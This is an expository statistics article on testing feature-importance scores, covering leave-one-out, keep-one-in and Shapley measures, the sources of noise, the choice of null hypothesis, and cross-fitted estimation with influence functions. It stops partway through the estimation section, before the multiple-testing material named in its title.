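# Hypothesis tests and multiple-testing correction for feature-importance scores

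## What an importance score estimates and why its size is not enough

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a guess about an outcome. For example, a hospital might enter a patient's age, blood pressure and lab results and get an estimated chance of death during the stay. Each input is called a feature, or covariate. Modern models, such as neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, combine their features in ways that are hard to see from the fitted model. Analysts therefore use data to compute importance scores, which estimate how much each feature contributes to prediction. Hospital administrators can use these scores to decide which measurements are worth collecting.

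Importance scores are computed from a limited sample, so a useless feature can get a large score by chance. Hypothesis tests measure how likely chance alone would be to produce a score at least that large. Multiple-testing corrections limit the false discoveries that result from testing many features at once.

### Three ways to score a feature

Leave-one-out, keep-one-in and Shapley scores are all based on predictiveness, which is how well the best predictor built from a given set of features performs. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) gives four common ways to measure it. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. Accuracy is how often the predicted class is right. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without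 it. Deviance measures how good the predicted probabilities are on a logarithmic scale, relative to a model with no features.

Let $V(S)$ be the predictiveness of the best possible predictor that uses only the features in the set $S$. Let $N$ be the full set of $p$ features and $\emptyset$ the empty set. With no features, the best predictor makes the same guess for every observation.

The leave-one-out score (also LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out) is the predictiveness lost on removing feature $j$ and refitting the model:

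$$V(N) - V(N \setminus \{j\})$$

The keep-one-in score is the predictiveness gained by using feature $j$ alone instead of nothing:

$$V(\{j\}) - V(\emptyset)$$

The Shapley score averages the gain from adding feature $j$ over every subset of the other features. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among cooperating players. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, apply it to predictiveness:

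$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\right]$$

The weights come from averaging over the orders in which features can be added to the model. If features are added one at a time, the Shapley score of feature $j$ is the average increase in predictiveness when $j$ is added, over all possible orders.

The same feature can get very different scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose the task is to predict people's weight, and height alone gives an R-squared of 0.30, arm span alone gives 0.28, and the two together give 0.31. Height's keep-one-in score is 0.30, but its leave-one-out score is only 0.31 − 0.28 = 0.03, because arm span carries nearly the same information. Its Shapley score is the average of the two, 0.165. Arm span's Shapley score is 0.145, and the two Shapley scores add up to 0.31, the R-squared of the whole model.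 All three of height's scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a score of zero means something different for each.

The popular SHAP software applies the same kind of averaging to a different quantity, a fitted model's individual predictions, and divides each prediction among the features. A feature's global SHAP importance is usually the average absolute size of its shares across predictions. That average measures how much the feature moves the model's output, whether or not doing so makes the predictions more accurate.

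### The true value and the estimate

$V(S)$ depends on the population, meaning every case that the process behind the data could produce, and on the best possible predictor. Analysts have access to neither, so they estimate the true score from a limited number of cases. They fit one model with the feature and another without it, measure how well each predicts, and subtract.

An estimated score can be negative even though the true score on any of these measures cannot. Extra information never makes the best possible predictor worse, but it can easily make a fitted one worse. Williamson and Feng allow for Shapley estimates slightly below zero.

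*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on their R package, separates three things an importance score can estimate: how one fitted model uses a feature, how much a learning algorithm relies on the feature when retrained repeatedly on fresh samples, and how much the feature matters in the population. People often treat an estimate of the first as an estimate of the last. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, warns against this because a feature that looks unimportant to a bad model may be very important to a good one. In what follows, true importance means the population value, which is what matters to a hospital deciding which blood test to buy.

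### Where the noise comes from

The most obvious source of noise in an importance score is the finite set of cases used to compute it. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) computed SHAP importances for a model of bike rentals from samples of 50 observations. The month and working-day features swapped places in the ranking depending on the sample. Over 1,000 independent samples, one ranking appeared in 69.4% and the other in 29.1%. An analyst with a single sample would have seen only one ranking, with no sign that another sample could reverse the two features.

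Training also adds noise to importance scores. A model fitted to a different sample would differ, and many algorithms make random choices during training, such as a neural network's starting weights. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), one experiment trained 50 models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and scored them all on the same test set. The importance order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and for 37% when the test set varied too.

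How much the top-ranked features change between training runs depends on the kind of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured the overlap between the top five features from two runs, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.80 for a boosted-tree model and 0.38 for a neural network, so two runs of the network typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

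The calculation itself also adds noise. An exact Shapley score needs the predictiveness of all $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features, which is over a billion subsets for 30 features, so software samples some of them at random. Williamson and Feng split the error of their estimator into a part from the sampled observations and a part from the sampled subsets. Permutation importance, which scores a feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much the predictions worsen, depends on the particular shuffles. This noise is easy to reduce by drawing more subsets or shuffles, but that doesn't make up for limited data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) argues that holding one model fixed and counting only the noise from the calculation understates the uncertainty about the process that generated the data.

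Importance scores can have systematic error as well as scatter. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on excess risk, the gap in performance between the fitted model and the best possible predictor. Part of that gap comes from a model family that cannot represent the true relationship, and the rest from limited training data and randomness in training. Averaging the importance scores of many models reduces scatter but leaves the average gap unchanged. Averaging the models' predictions first, and then scoring the combined predictor, shrinks the gap. This matters for testing because a standard error measures only scatter. If a model cannot learn how a feature helps prediction, the feature's score can be far too low and still have a small standard error.

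### From a score to a test

The standard error of an estimate is how much the estimate would typically vary if someone could repeat the whole study on new samples. Usually nobody can, so statisticians estimate the standard error from the one sample they have.

Suppose an analyst computes leave-one-out scores for two features, A and B, on the same 400 test cases. For each case, the analyst records how much the feature reduced the squared prediction error, divided by the outcome's variance, so the average reduction is the gain in R-squared. If we treat the fitted models as fixed, the standard error of each feature's average is the standard deviation of its 400 reductions divided by $\sqrt{400} = 20$.

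| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of the gains | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Standard error | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Score divided by standard error (z) | 1.33 | 5 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.09 | 0.0000003 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.009 to 0.049 | 0.006 to 0.014 |

Feature A's importance score is twice feature B's, but the evidence that B matters is far stronger. This is because A helps a lot on some cases and hurts nearly as much on others, while B helps a little on almost every case.

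To make "evidence" precise, start from a null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to knock down. Here it is the zero-importance null: the feature's true importance is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least this large if the null were true. It is one-sided because true importance cannot be negative, so only large positive scores count against the null. A useless feature with A's standard error would score 0.020 or more about 9% of the time. For a useless feature with B's standard error, a score of 0.010 would be a freak event, roughly one in 3.5 million. (The p-value is *not* the probability that the feature is useless, which would also depend on how plausible that was beforehand.)

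These figures assume that the estimate is normally distributed around the true value. For a leave-one-out score, that assumption can fail exactly when the true value is zero, so the real test is harder than this calculation.

An analyst who rejects the null whenever the p-value is below 0.05 accepts a 5% chance of calling an unimportant feature important, which is a type I error. Under that rule B passes and A does not. But A's failure is weak evidence that A is useless, because the test had little power, meaning a low probability of rejecting the null when the feature does matter. If A's true importance were 0.020, a study with this standard error would detect it only about 38% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take a standard error of about 0.008. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would require roughly three and a half times as many cases.

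The confidence interval gives the same information on the scale of the score. The method for building a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A's interval contains zero but also 0.049, which is several times the largest plausible value for B. A might be the most valuable feature in the data set or have no value, and 400 cases are too few to tell which. B almost certainly has some value, but a small one. Whether a gain of 0.010 in R-squared is large enough to matter depends on the application, as Williamson and colleagues say of their own measure, and cannot be determined from a p-value.

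Even the ranking of A above B is uncertain. The difference between their scores is 0.010, with a standard error of about 0.015 if the two errors are independent. If both true values equaled the estimates, a repeat of the study would rank B above A about one time in four.

### What a ranked bar chart leaves out

A bar chart of A and B would show one bar twice as long as the other but not their standard errors, so readers couldn't tell that the feature with the shorter bar is more likely to be important. They also couldn't tell how many features the analyst scored before plotting the longest bars, which matters because the highest score among hundreds of useless features will look impressive by chance.

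People act on how features rank by importance. The motivating example in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) is a scientist who models disease risk from patients' genetic profiles and picks the highest-scoring genes for further study, caring more about the ranking than the scores.

Common software encourages readers to judge importance scores by size alone. According to its guide, SHAP's *bar plot* shows mean absolute values, with at most ten bars by default. The plotting function has options for ordering the bars and grouping redundant features, but none for intervals or standard errors. This gap partly motivates *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), which develops confidence intervals for the kind of quantities these charts plot. The chart in LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, plots either the number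 of times the model splits on a feature or the total gain from those splits.

A measure of spread can mislead too. The scikit-learn function *sklearn.inspection.permutation_importance* returns a standard deviation with each mean score, but it only measures the spread across repeated shuffles of one data set with one fitted model. It does not show how much the score would vary with new data or a refitted model. An example in the function's documentation has six rows of data, and more shuffles would not make up for having so few.

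Burk and colleagues compared nine R and Python packages, including their own, and found that three offered confidence intervals or tests for the scores. A large score can lack statistical support in real data too. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) analyzed a COVID-19 vaccine trial in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*. Age had the largest score of six features on all three measures, but no test showed that it was important.

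Testing each feature's importance score takes five steps. First, before looking at the scores, the analyst states the hypothesis by choosing a measure whose zero value matches the question. Picking the highest-scoring feature and then testing it as if it were the only candidate makes the p-value too small. Second, the analyst estimates the score and its standard error, and third, tests the estimate against zero. Fourth, the analyst adjusts for the number of tests, since a 5% threshold applied to 100 useless features would flag about five of them as important. Finally, the analyst checks that the test has its stated error rate on similar data, and reports the scores with their intervals, the adjusted p-values and the number of features tested.

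## Choosing which kind of zero importance to test

A feature can have zero importance to a fitted model but not in the population, or zero importance on one measure but not on another. An analyst therefore has to choose both the target, meaning what the score is supposed to describe, and the measure before testing.

### One model, a learning algorithm or the population

For a single fitted model, the null hypothesis of zero importance is that removing the feature's information would not change the model's average error on new cases. Burk and colleagues describe tests that compare the model's errors case by case on a single test set, and the results apply only to that model.

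For a learning algorithm, the null concerns the average over many models, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. Suppose a bike-rental company retrains its demand forecast every month and wants to know whether to keep buying humidity readings. Testing only last month's model wouldn't answer this, because next month's model may use humidity differently. The analyst refits the model with and without humidity on repeated subsamples and tests the average difference in error, using a standard error corrected for the overlap between subsamples. True importance can be negative under this definition. With a few hundred cases, a weak feature may add more noise than information to the fit, and the company would forecast better without it.

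The population-level null hypothesis is that the best possible predictor does no better with the feature than without it. Williamson and colleagues call this difference in performance intrinsic importance, because its definition doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. Fitted models only estimate it, and *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) splits the resulting error into two parts. Model error arises because the fitted models fall short of the best possible predictors, and estimation error arises because the analyst evaluates them on a finite sample. A bigger test set reduces only the estimation error.

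The choice of target can change the ranking a lot. Williamson and Feng trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict death in hospital from 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, which describes a fitted model, and by their own estimates of population Shapley scores. The two kinds of model put about 68% of feature pairs in the same order by SHAP value and about 86% by population score (the paper reports Kendall's tau of 0.37 and 0.71). Agreement doesn't prove that the population estimates are right, but they were also closer than SHAP to the true values in a simulation where those were known.

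### When a fixed model needs no test

One objection to testing at all is that a fixed model has a definite score on a fixed data set, and enough shuffles of a feature, or enough sampled subsets, make the calculation error negligible. If the score is then 0.013, it is not zero, and a p-value adds nothing.

This is correct when the question is only about the model. de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, discuss a bank that wants to tell customers how to get a loan from its model. If the model rejected someone because of their credit score, the credit score is the explanation, even if income actually determines whether they would repay. The same applies to an engineer checking whether a model relies on a column it shouldn't.

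The importance calculation supports the claim that this model uses income, but not that income predicts default. Even the claim that the model will rely on income for next year's applicants goes beyond the data at hand, and needs a standard error that allows for new cases.

Even an exact importance score can mislead about whether a feature is related to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts $x_1 - x_2$, where $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ and neither is related to the outcome. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling $X_1$ alone raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so $X_1$ has a permutation importance of exactly 2 even though it is useless for predicting the outcome.

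This can also happen with ordinary training. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to simulated data containing two nearly identical, irrelevant features. The model learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, and permutation importance flagged both features even though the model predicted accurately, with an R-squared of 0.997 on test data.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, are more optimistic about permutation importance. They prove, under standard assumptions about the noise, that it is zero for the best possible predictor exactly when the feature adds no predictive information beyond the other features. Fitted models came close to this in their experiments, but the proof is about the population and carries over to a fitted model only if that model is close enough to the best possible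 predictor. They also know of no fully valid test for permutation importance.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In an example from de Marchi and colleagues, a researcher audits a model for racial bias. The model may ignore race because address and medical history carry the same information, so the researcher finds no bias even though the data are biased.

A randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, is an extreme case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that feature attribution can produce plausible explanations for such networks. Its title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and, with the standard analyses of the time, found brain regions predictive of social emotions. The attribution scores may describe the random network accurately, but they contain no information about the data.

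### Two correlated features, three answers

From here on the target is the population, and the remaining choice is the measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues open their paper with a case like this one. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.6, and let $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of both features. Measure predictiveness by explained variance, which is R-squared multiplied by the variance of $Y$:

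$$V(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_S]\big)$$

With no features, the best guess is a constant, so $V(\emptyset) = 0$. With $X_1$, the best guess is $X_1$ itself, which has variance 1. With $X_2$ alone, the best guess of $X_1$, and so of $Y$, is $0.6X_2$, which has variance $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With both features, the best guess is still $X_1$, so $V(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The scores follow by subtraction:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
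|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Keep-one-in | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.36 − 0 = 0.36 |
| Shapley | (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82 | (0.36 + 0) / 2 = 0.18 |

With enough data, a valid test of the Shapley or keep-one-in null would reject it for $X_2$. This would not be a type I error because both of those nulls are false, even though the leave-one-out null is true.

When the correlation is $\rho$, the leave-one-out score of $X_1$ is $1 - \rho^2$, which is only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99. If $X_2$ is a perfect duplicate of $X_1$, then $V(\{1\}) = V(\{2\}) = V(\{1,2\}) = 1$, and both features have a leave-one-out score of exactly zero. Either feature can be dropped if the other stays, but dropping every feature with a score of zero would remove both and lose all the predictive power. Scoring the pair as a group gives 1.

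### Conditional independence

A feature $X_j$ is conditionally independent of the outcome, given the other features $X_{-j}$, if learning $X_j$ would not change the probability of any outcome for someone who already knew the others:

$$P(Y \le y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \le y \mid X_{-j}) \quad \text{for every } y$$

Conditional independence is usually written $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$. In the correlated example, $X_2$ is conditionally independent of $Y$ given $X_1$, but cases with a high $X_2$ still tend to have a high $Y$.

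Conditional independence always makes the leave-one-out score zero. Whether a zero score implies conditional independence depends on how the analyst measures predictiveness. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, prove that it does for any strictly proper loss, such as deviance. A forecaster can minimize such a loss on average only by reporting the true probabilities. R-squared can fail because the best predictor under squared error is the mean outcome, so a feature that changes only the spread of outcomes scores zero. For example, a drug that makes blood pressure more erratic without changing its average would have a leave-one-out score of zero in R-squared, even though knowing about it would help forecast the chance of a dangerous reading. This problem does not arise for a yes-or-no outcome, because the mean is the probability.

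Accuracy is worse because it can miss a feature that changes the probability of an outcome without changing the best guess. Suppose a blood test can move a patient's risk of death from 10% to 30%. The best guess is "survives" either way, so the test adds nothing to accuracy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues list accuracy among the measures for which a zero leave-one-out score matches conditional independence, but this example is an exception. Deviance and R-squared are better choices for testing conditional independence with a binary outcome.

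The keep-one-in null corresponds to plain independence between the feature and the outcome, with the same caveats. Neither plain nor conditional independence implies the other. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ. One coin alone doesn't help predict the outcome, so its keep-one-in score is zero. The two coins together determine the outcome, so removing either one lowers R-squared from 1 to 0.

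Extra information never makes the best possible predictor worse, so every gain averaged in a Shapley score is zero or positive, and the score is zero only if every gain is zero. The Shapley null is therefore that the feature adds nothing to any subset of the others, from the empty set to the full set. This is the strictest of the three nulls, so rejecting it establishes the least. Rejection shows that the feature adds something to at least one subset, without showing which one.

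### The dispute over Shapley scores

Reyero Lobo and colleagues think every importance measure should satisfy one minimal axiom, that a feature has zero importance if and only if it is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features. The axiom leaves open how to rank the features that matter. Leave-one-out scores satisfy it under the paper's noise assumptions, but keep-one-in and Shapley scores do not, as the $X_2$ example shows.

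They are concerned with scientific discovery. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease could get a long list of genes that only correlate with the relevant ones, each with a truly positive Shapley score, and more data would make the list longer. They simulated ten correlated features, five of which determined the outcome, and plotted the scores for one irrelevant feature. Only the methods that estimate Shapley or keep-one-in scores gave that feature a nonzero score.

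Zheng and Raskutti give an example of how large such scores can get. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, and let $X_2$, $X_3$ and $Y$ each equal the previous variable plus independent standard normal noise. Given $X_3$, the other two features don't help predict $Y$. But the Shapley scores, which sum to the explained variance of 3, are 0.33 for $X_1$, 0.83 for $X_2$ and 1.83 for $X_3$.

That example also shows a drawback of leave-one-out scores if the biologist is looking for causes. Suppose the chain is causal, so that $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $X_3$, which affects $Y$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are causes of the outcome, but both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Williamson and Feng warn against a causal reading of their Shapley scores, and the warning applies equally to leave-one-out.

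The case for Shapley scores is strongest when several features record nearly the same thing. Williamson and Feng point out that if two duplicate features are predictive, leave-one-out gives both zero, while Shapley gives both the same positive score. Their intensive-care data included the minimum, mean and maximum of each patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard rating of consciousness. They estimated that this measurement was the most important predictor of death. Yet removing one of the three summaries would probably reduce predictive performance only slightly, because the other two could replace it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen treat each measure as suited to a different purpose, and say that giving a proxy a share of the credit "is not an error".

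Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out duplicates by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they advise analysts to filter out repeats or pick one representative beforehand. This doesn't help with a feature that has a correlation of 0.99 with another. Its leave-one-out score of 0.02 satisfies the axiom but would take a great deal of data to tell apart from zero.

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) criticize both leave-one-out and Shapley scores. They note that with $d$ identical features, leave-one-out gives each one zero, and Shapley gives each one $1/d$ of the explained variance, which also approaches zero as $d$ grows. So Shapley scores spread the problem of correlation across the features rather than removing it.

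They also question the usual argument for Shapley scores, that no other rule satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the total (efficiency), features that contribute equally to every subset must get equal scores (symmetry), a feature that never contributes must get zero (dummy), and adding two value functions must add their scores (linearity). These axioms make sense for dividing a payout among players, but Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care how a feature performs in the many subsets that predict badly, and why importance should add up when features interact. They also find Shapley scores hard to interpret, because a score of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a leave-one-out score is the increase in error from dropping the feature.

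Their own axioms are based on the view that a feature's importance should not depend on its correlation with other features, and that in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. One way to get closer to this is to divide the leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the example with correlation 0.6, that part is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$ for both features. The adjusted score of $X_1$ is $0.64 / 0.64 = 1$, its squared coefficient, and $X_2$ still gets zero. The adjustment changes the size of a score but not whether it is zero, so the null hypothesis is the same.

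The adjustment becomes unstable at high correlations because it divides one very small number by another. A fuller correction, which computes what the leave-one-out score would have been if the features were independent, requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the adjusted leave-one-out score. For exact duplicates, they think it is sensible to conclude that no one can estimate either feature's importance separately.

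Zheng and Raskutti try to combine the two approaches by taking the minimum of a feature's gains over all subsets instead of the average. The minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero, if a feature that adds nothing to one subset also adds nothing to any larger one. The two coins violate that condition because each adds nothing to the empty set, which makes its minimum zero, but is needed once the other coin is known. Zheng and Raskutti assume that such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption that may be reasonable for many data sets but is hard to check.

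For a biologist who wants genes with information that no other gene provides, Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right, and a significant Shapley score is the wrong evidence. But three leave-one-out scores near zero would badly mislead someone who has three versions of the same consciousness measurement and wants to know whether consciousness matters for survival.

### When a feature matters but its score is near zero

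Morzywołek and colleagues list situations in which each measure must be small even though the feature matters. Their paper is about how treatment effects vary between patients, but the same reasoning applies to prediction.

Keep-one-in importance is near zero for a feature that works only through interactions, like the coins. Leave-one-out importance is near zero for a feature that is highly correlated with even one other. If the feature is highly correlated with many others, its Shapley score is also near zero. For example, twenty near-copies that jointly account for an R-squared of 0.40 get about 0.02 each.

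Sometimes a feature helps when combined with some of the others, but not alone or with all of them. Keep-one-in and leave-one-out are then both near zero, and only the Shapley score detects the feature. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is $Z \times W$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features, and a third feature $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$. Suppose the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.6. $Q$ doesn't help alone or when $Z$ and $W$ are both included. When only $W$ is included, adding $Q$ explains 0.36 of the variance because $Q$ can stand in for $Z$. That gain has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley average, so the Shapley score of $Q$ is 0.06.

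Finally, a feature may help only when *all* the others are present. For example, suppose the features are twenty fair coin flips and the outcome is 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. Removing any one flip lowers R-squared from 1 to 0, so every leave-one-out score is 1. Every keep-one-in score is 0, and every Shapley score is 1/20.

These cases matter because a test has little power when the true score is near zero. A non-significant leave-one-out score is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant if the data contain a close substitute for it, so the correlations between features are worth checking before interpreting the score.

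### Matching the question to the null

A good rule is to write down the decision first, then ask which quantity would be zero if the feature didn't matter to that decision. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which ones are associated with a disease, which are strictly necessary for the best prediction, or whether some set of biomarkers can replace another one, and each of these questions has a different null hypothesis.

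| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Does this deployed model rely on the feature? | Nothing: compute the score for that model |
| Will our models predict worse if we stop using the feature? | The learning algorithm's average leave-one-out score is zero |
| Is the feature worth measuring, given everything else we collect? | The population leave-one-out score is zero |
| Could the feature be useful when nothing else is available? | The keep-one-in score is zero |
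| Does the feature add anything to a particular set $G$? | $V(G \cup \{j\}) - V(G)$ is zero |
| Does the feature add anything to any set of the others? | The Shapley score is zero |
| Do several near-duplicates matter between them? | The leave-one-out score of the whole group is zero |

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley scores for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing. The goal there is usually to estimate how large each measurement's share is, so a confidence interval is more useful than a test against zero.

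If two rows of the table seem to fit, the analyst can test both, but both tests then count toward the total when correcting for multiple testing. Running all three measures and reporting whichever comes out significant is another form of selection after seeing the scores.

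## Estimating a leave-one-out score and its standard error

The leave-one-out score compares two predictors that nobody has: the best possible one that uses every feature, and the best possible one that lacks feature $j$. Williamson and colleagues estimate the score by putting fitted models in place of the best predictors and a sample in place of the population, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. The analyst fits a full model $\hat f$ on all the features and a reduced model $\hat f_{-j}$ on all the features except $j$. Both models then predict the outcome for held-out cases, which neither model saw in training, and the analyst subtracts one model's predictiveness from the other's. For R-squared, the estimate is

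$$\hat\psi_j = \left[1 - \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat f(X_i))^2}{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2}\right] - \left[1 - \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat f_{-j}(X_i))^2}{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2}\right]$$

where the sums run over the held-out cases and $\bar Y$ is their average outcome. The ones cancel, which leaves the extra squared error from dropping the feature, as a share of the outcome's total variation. If the total variation is 400, the full model's squared errors add up to 284 and the reduced model's to 296, the score is 12/400 = 0.03.

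The other measures work the same way, but each needs its own condition for the theory below to hold:

| Measure | Score on the held-out cases | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | Squared error added by dropping the feature, over total variation | None beyond a bounded outcome |
| Deviance | Log-likelihood lost by dropping the feature, relative to that of always predicting the base rate | Predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 |
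| Accuracy | Share of cases the full model classifies correctly, minus the reduced model's share | Few cases have a true probability near 50% |
| AUC | Share of positive-negative pairs the full model ranks correctly, minus the reduced model's share | Few pairs have nearly equal true probabilities |

*Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score* gives an example of the AUC version. In its model for predicting which patients will gain at least 10% of their body weight, including age raised the AUC by about 0.06 and including a genetic risk score raised it by 0.02.

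### Why small fitting errors hardly matter

A flexible model's error relative to the best predictor usually shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate for a sample average. Many plug-in estimates have this same slow error and need a correction. The leave-one-out score mostly avoids the problem because the best predictor, by definition, maximizes predictiveness. Predictiveness is almost flat near its maximum, so a small error in the fitted predictor lowers it very little.

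For R-squared this can be worked out exactly. Let $\mu(X)$ be the best predictor, which is the mean outcome given the features, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $Y$. The leftover $Y - \mu(X)$ is uncorrelated with every function of the features, so the cross term vanishes when the square is expanded, and any other predictor $f$ has

$$\text{R-squared of } f = \text{R-squared of } \mu - \frac{E[(f(X) - \mu(X))^2]}{\sigma^2}$$

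A model's R-squared is 0.01 too low if its typical error is 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, and 0.0025 too low if its typical error is 0.05 standard deviations.

The same reasoning works for accuracy, though less directly. A small error in a predicted probability changes the predicted class only for cases near 50%. There are few such cases, and choosing the less likely class for one of them lowers expected accuracy only slightly. The number of affected cases and the loss per case both shrink with the error, so the total loss shrinks with its square. For accuracy and AUC, however, the proof uses the model's largest error over all cases, which is harder to keep small than its typical error.

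The squared error must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ to be negligible next to sampling noise, so the error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 cases, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. A simple regression with the right form easily meets this requirement, but a flexible model may not. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, the best achievable error for a function of $d$ features with $s$ derivatives shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is fast enough only if $s$ is more than $d/2$. With 30 features, the function would need more than 15 derivatives, unless it has a simpler structure, such as depending on only a few features.

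The difference in prediction error is a safer estimate of a leave-one-out score than the squared gap between the two fitted models. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that in the population, the drop in R-squared times the variance of $Y$ equals the average squared gap between the two best predictors, $E[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X))^2]$. They therefore estimate the score by averaging the squared gap between the fitted models. Suppose the true score is 0.030, the outcome has variance 1, the reduced model is perfect, and the full model understates the feature's effect by 10%, as models that shrink their coefficients tend to do. The difference in squared error is then $0.030 \times (1 - 0.1^2) = 0.0297$, which is 1% too low, while the squared gap is $0.030 \times 0.9^2 = 0.0243$, which is 19% too low.

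### What cross-fitting removes

A flexible model looks better than it is when evaluated on its own training data, because it has partly fit the noise in the outcomes. The theory can allow for this only by limiting the complexity of the fitting algorithm, and random forests and boosted trees can easily exceed that limit. Evaluating on held-out cases removes the limit, but the model's error must still shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

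A single held-out set wastes data, so Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting. With 2,000 cases and five folds, each pair of models trains on 1,600 cases and predicts the other 400. The analyst averages the five folds' scores, so every case is used once to evaluate models that were not trained on it. The full models can be reused for every feature, so the 37 features in the intensive-care data described earlier would take 5 × 38 = 190 fits.

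Williamson and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two important features, generating 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. With cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals (the share that contained the true score) approached 95% for every algorithm as the sample grew. Without it, coverage did not reach 95% for random forests or for a weighted combination of several algorithms, and in some settings the random-forest intervals almost never contained the true score. Cross-fitting made little difference for a regression model of the correct form.

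The standard error should also be cross-fitted. Pairing a cross-fitted score with a standard error computed from training-set predictions sometimes lowered coverage. Even with cross-fitting, adding many irrelevant features at small sample sizes biased the scores of the important ones and lowered coverage, although both problems diminished with more data.

### The influence function

Since fitting errors drop out, the remaining noise comes from which cases happened to be in the sample. The influence function gives each case's contribution to that noise. For the leave-one-out score in R-squared, with true value $\psi$, it is

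$$\varphi(X, Y) = \frac{(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2 - (Y - \mu(X))^2}{\sigma^2} - \psi\,\frac{(Y - E[Y])^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first part is how much the feature reduced the squared error on this case. The second part is there because the estimate divides by the variance of the outcome, which also has to be estimated. Each part has an average of $\psi$ in the population, so $\varphi$ averages to zero. (The R-squared formula printed in the appendix of Williamson and colleagues does not, so anyone coding this by hand should use the form above.)

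In large samples, the estimate is approximately the true score plus the average of $\varphi$ over the $n$ cases. Suppose the outcome has variance 1, the true score is 0.03, and one patient's outcome is 2 units above the mean. The full model predicted 0.9 above the mean and the reduced model 0.7, so their squared errors are 1.21 and 1.69, a difference of 0.48. This patient's $\varphi$ is $0.48 - 0.03 \times 4 = 0.36$. In a sample of 2,000, the patient raises the estimate by 0.36/2,000, or 0.00018.

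The variance of the estimate is the variance of $\varphi$ divided by $n$. The analyst calculates $\hat\varphi_i$ for each held-out case, using the fitted models and the estimated score, and then computes

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\varphi_i^2, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \hat\psi_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt n}$$

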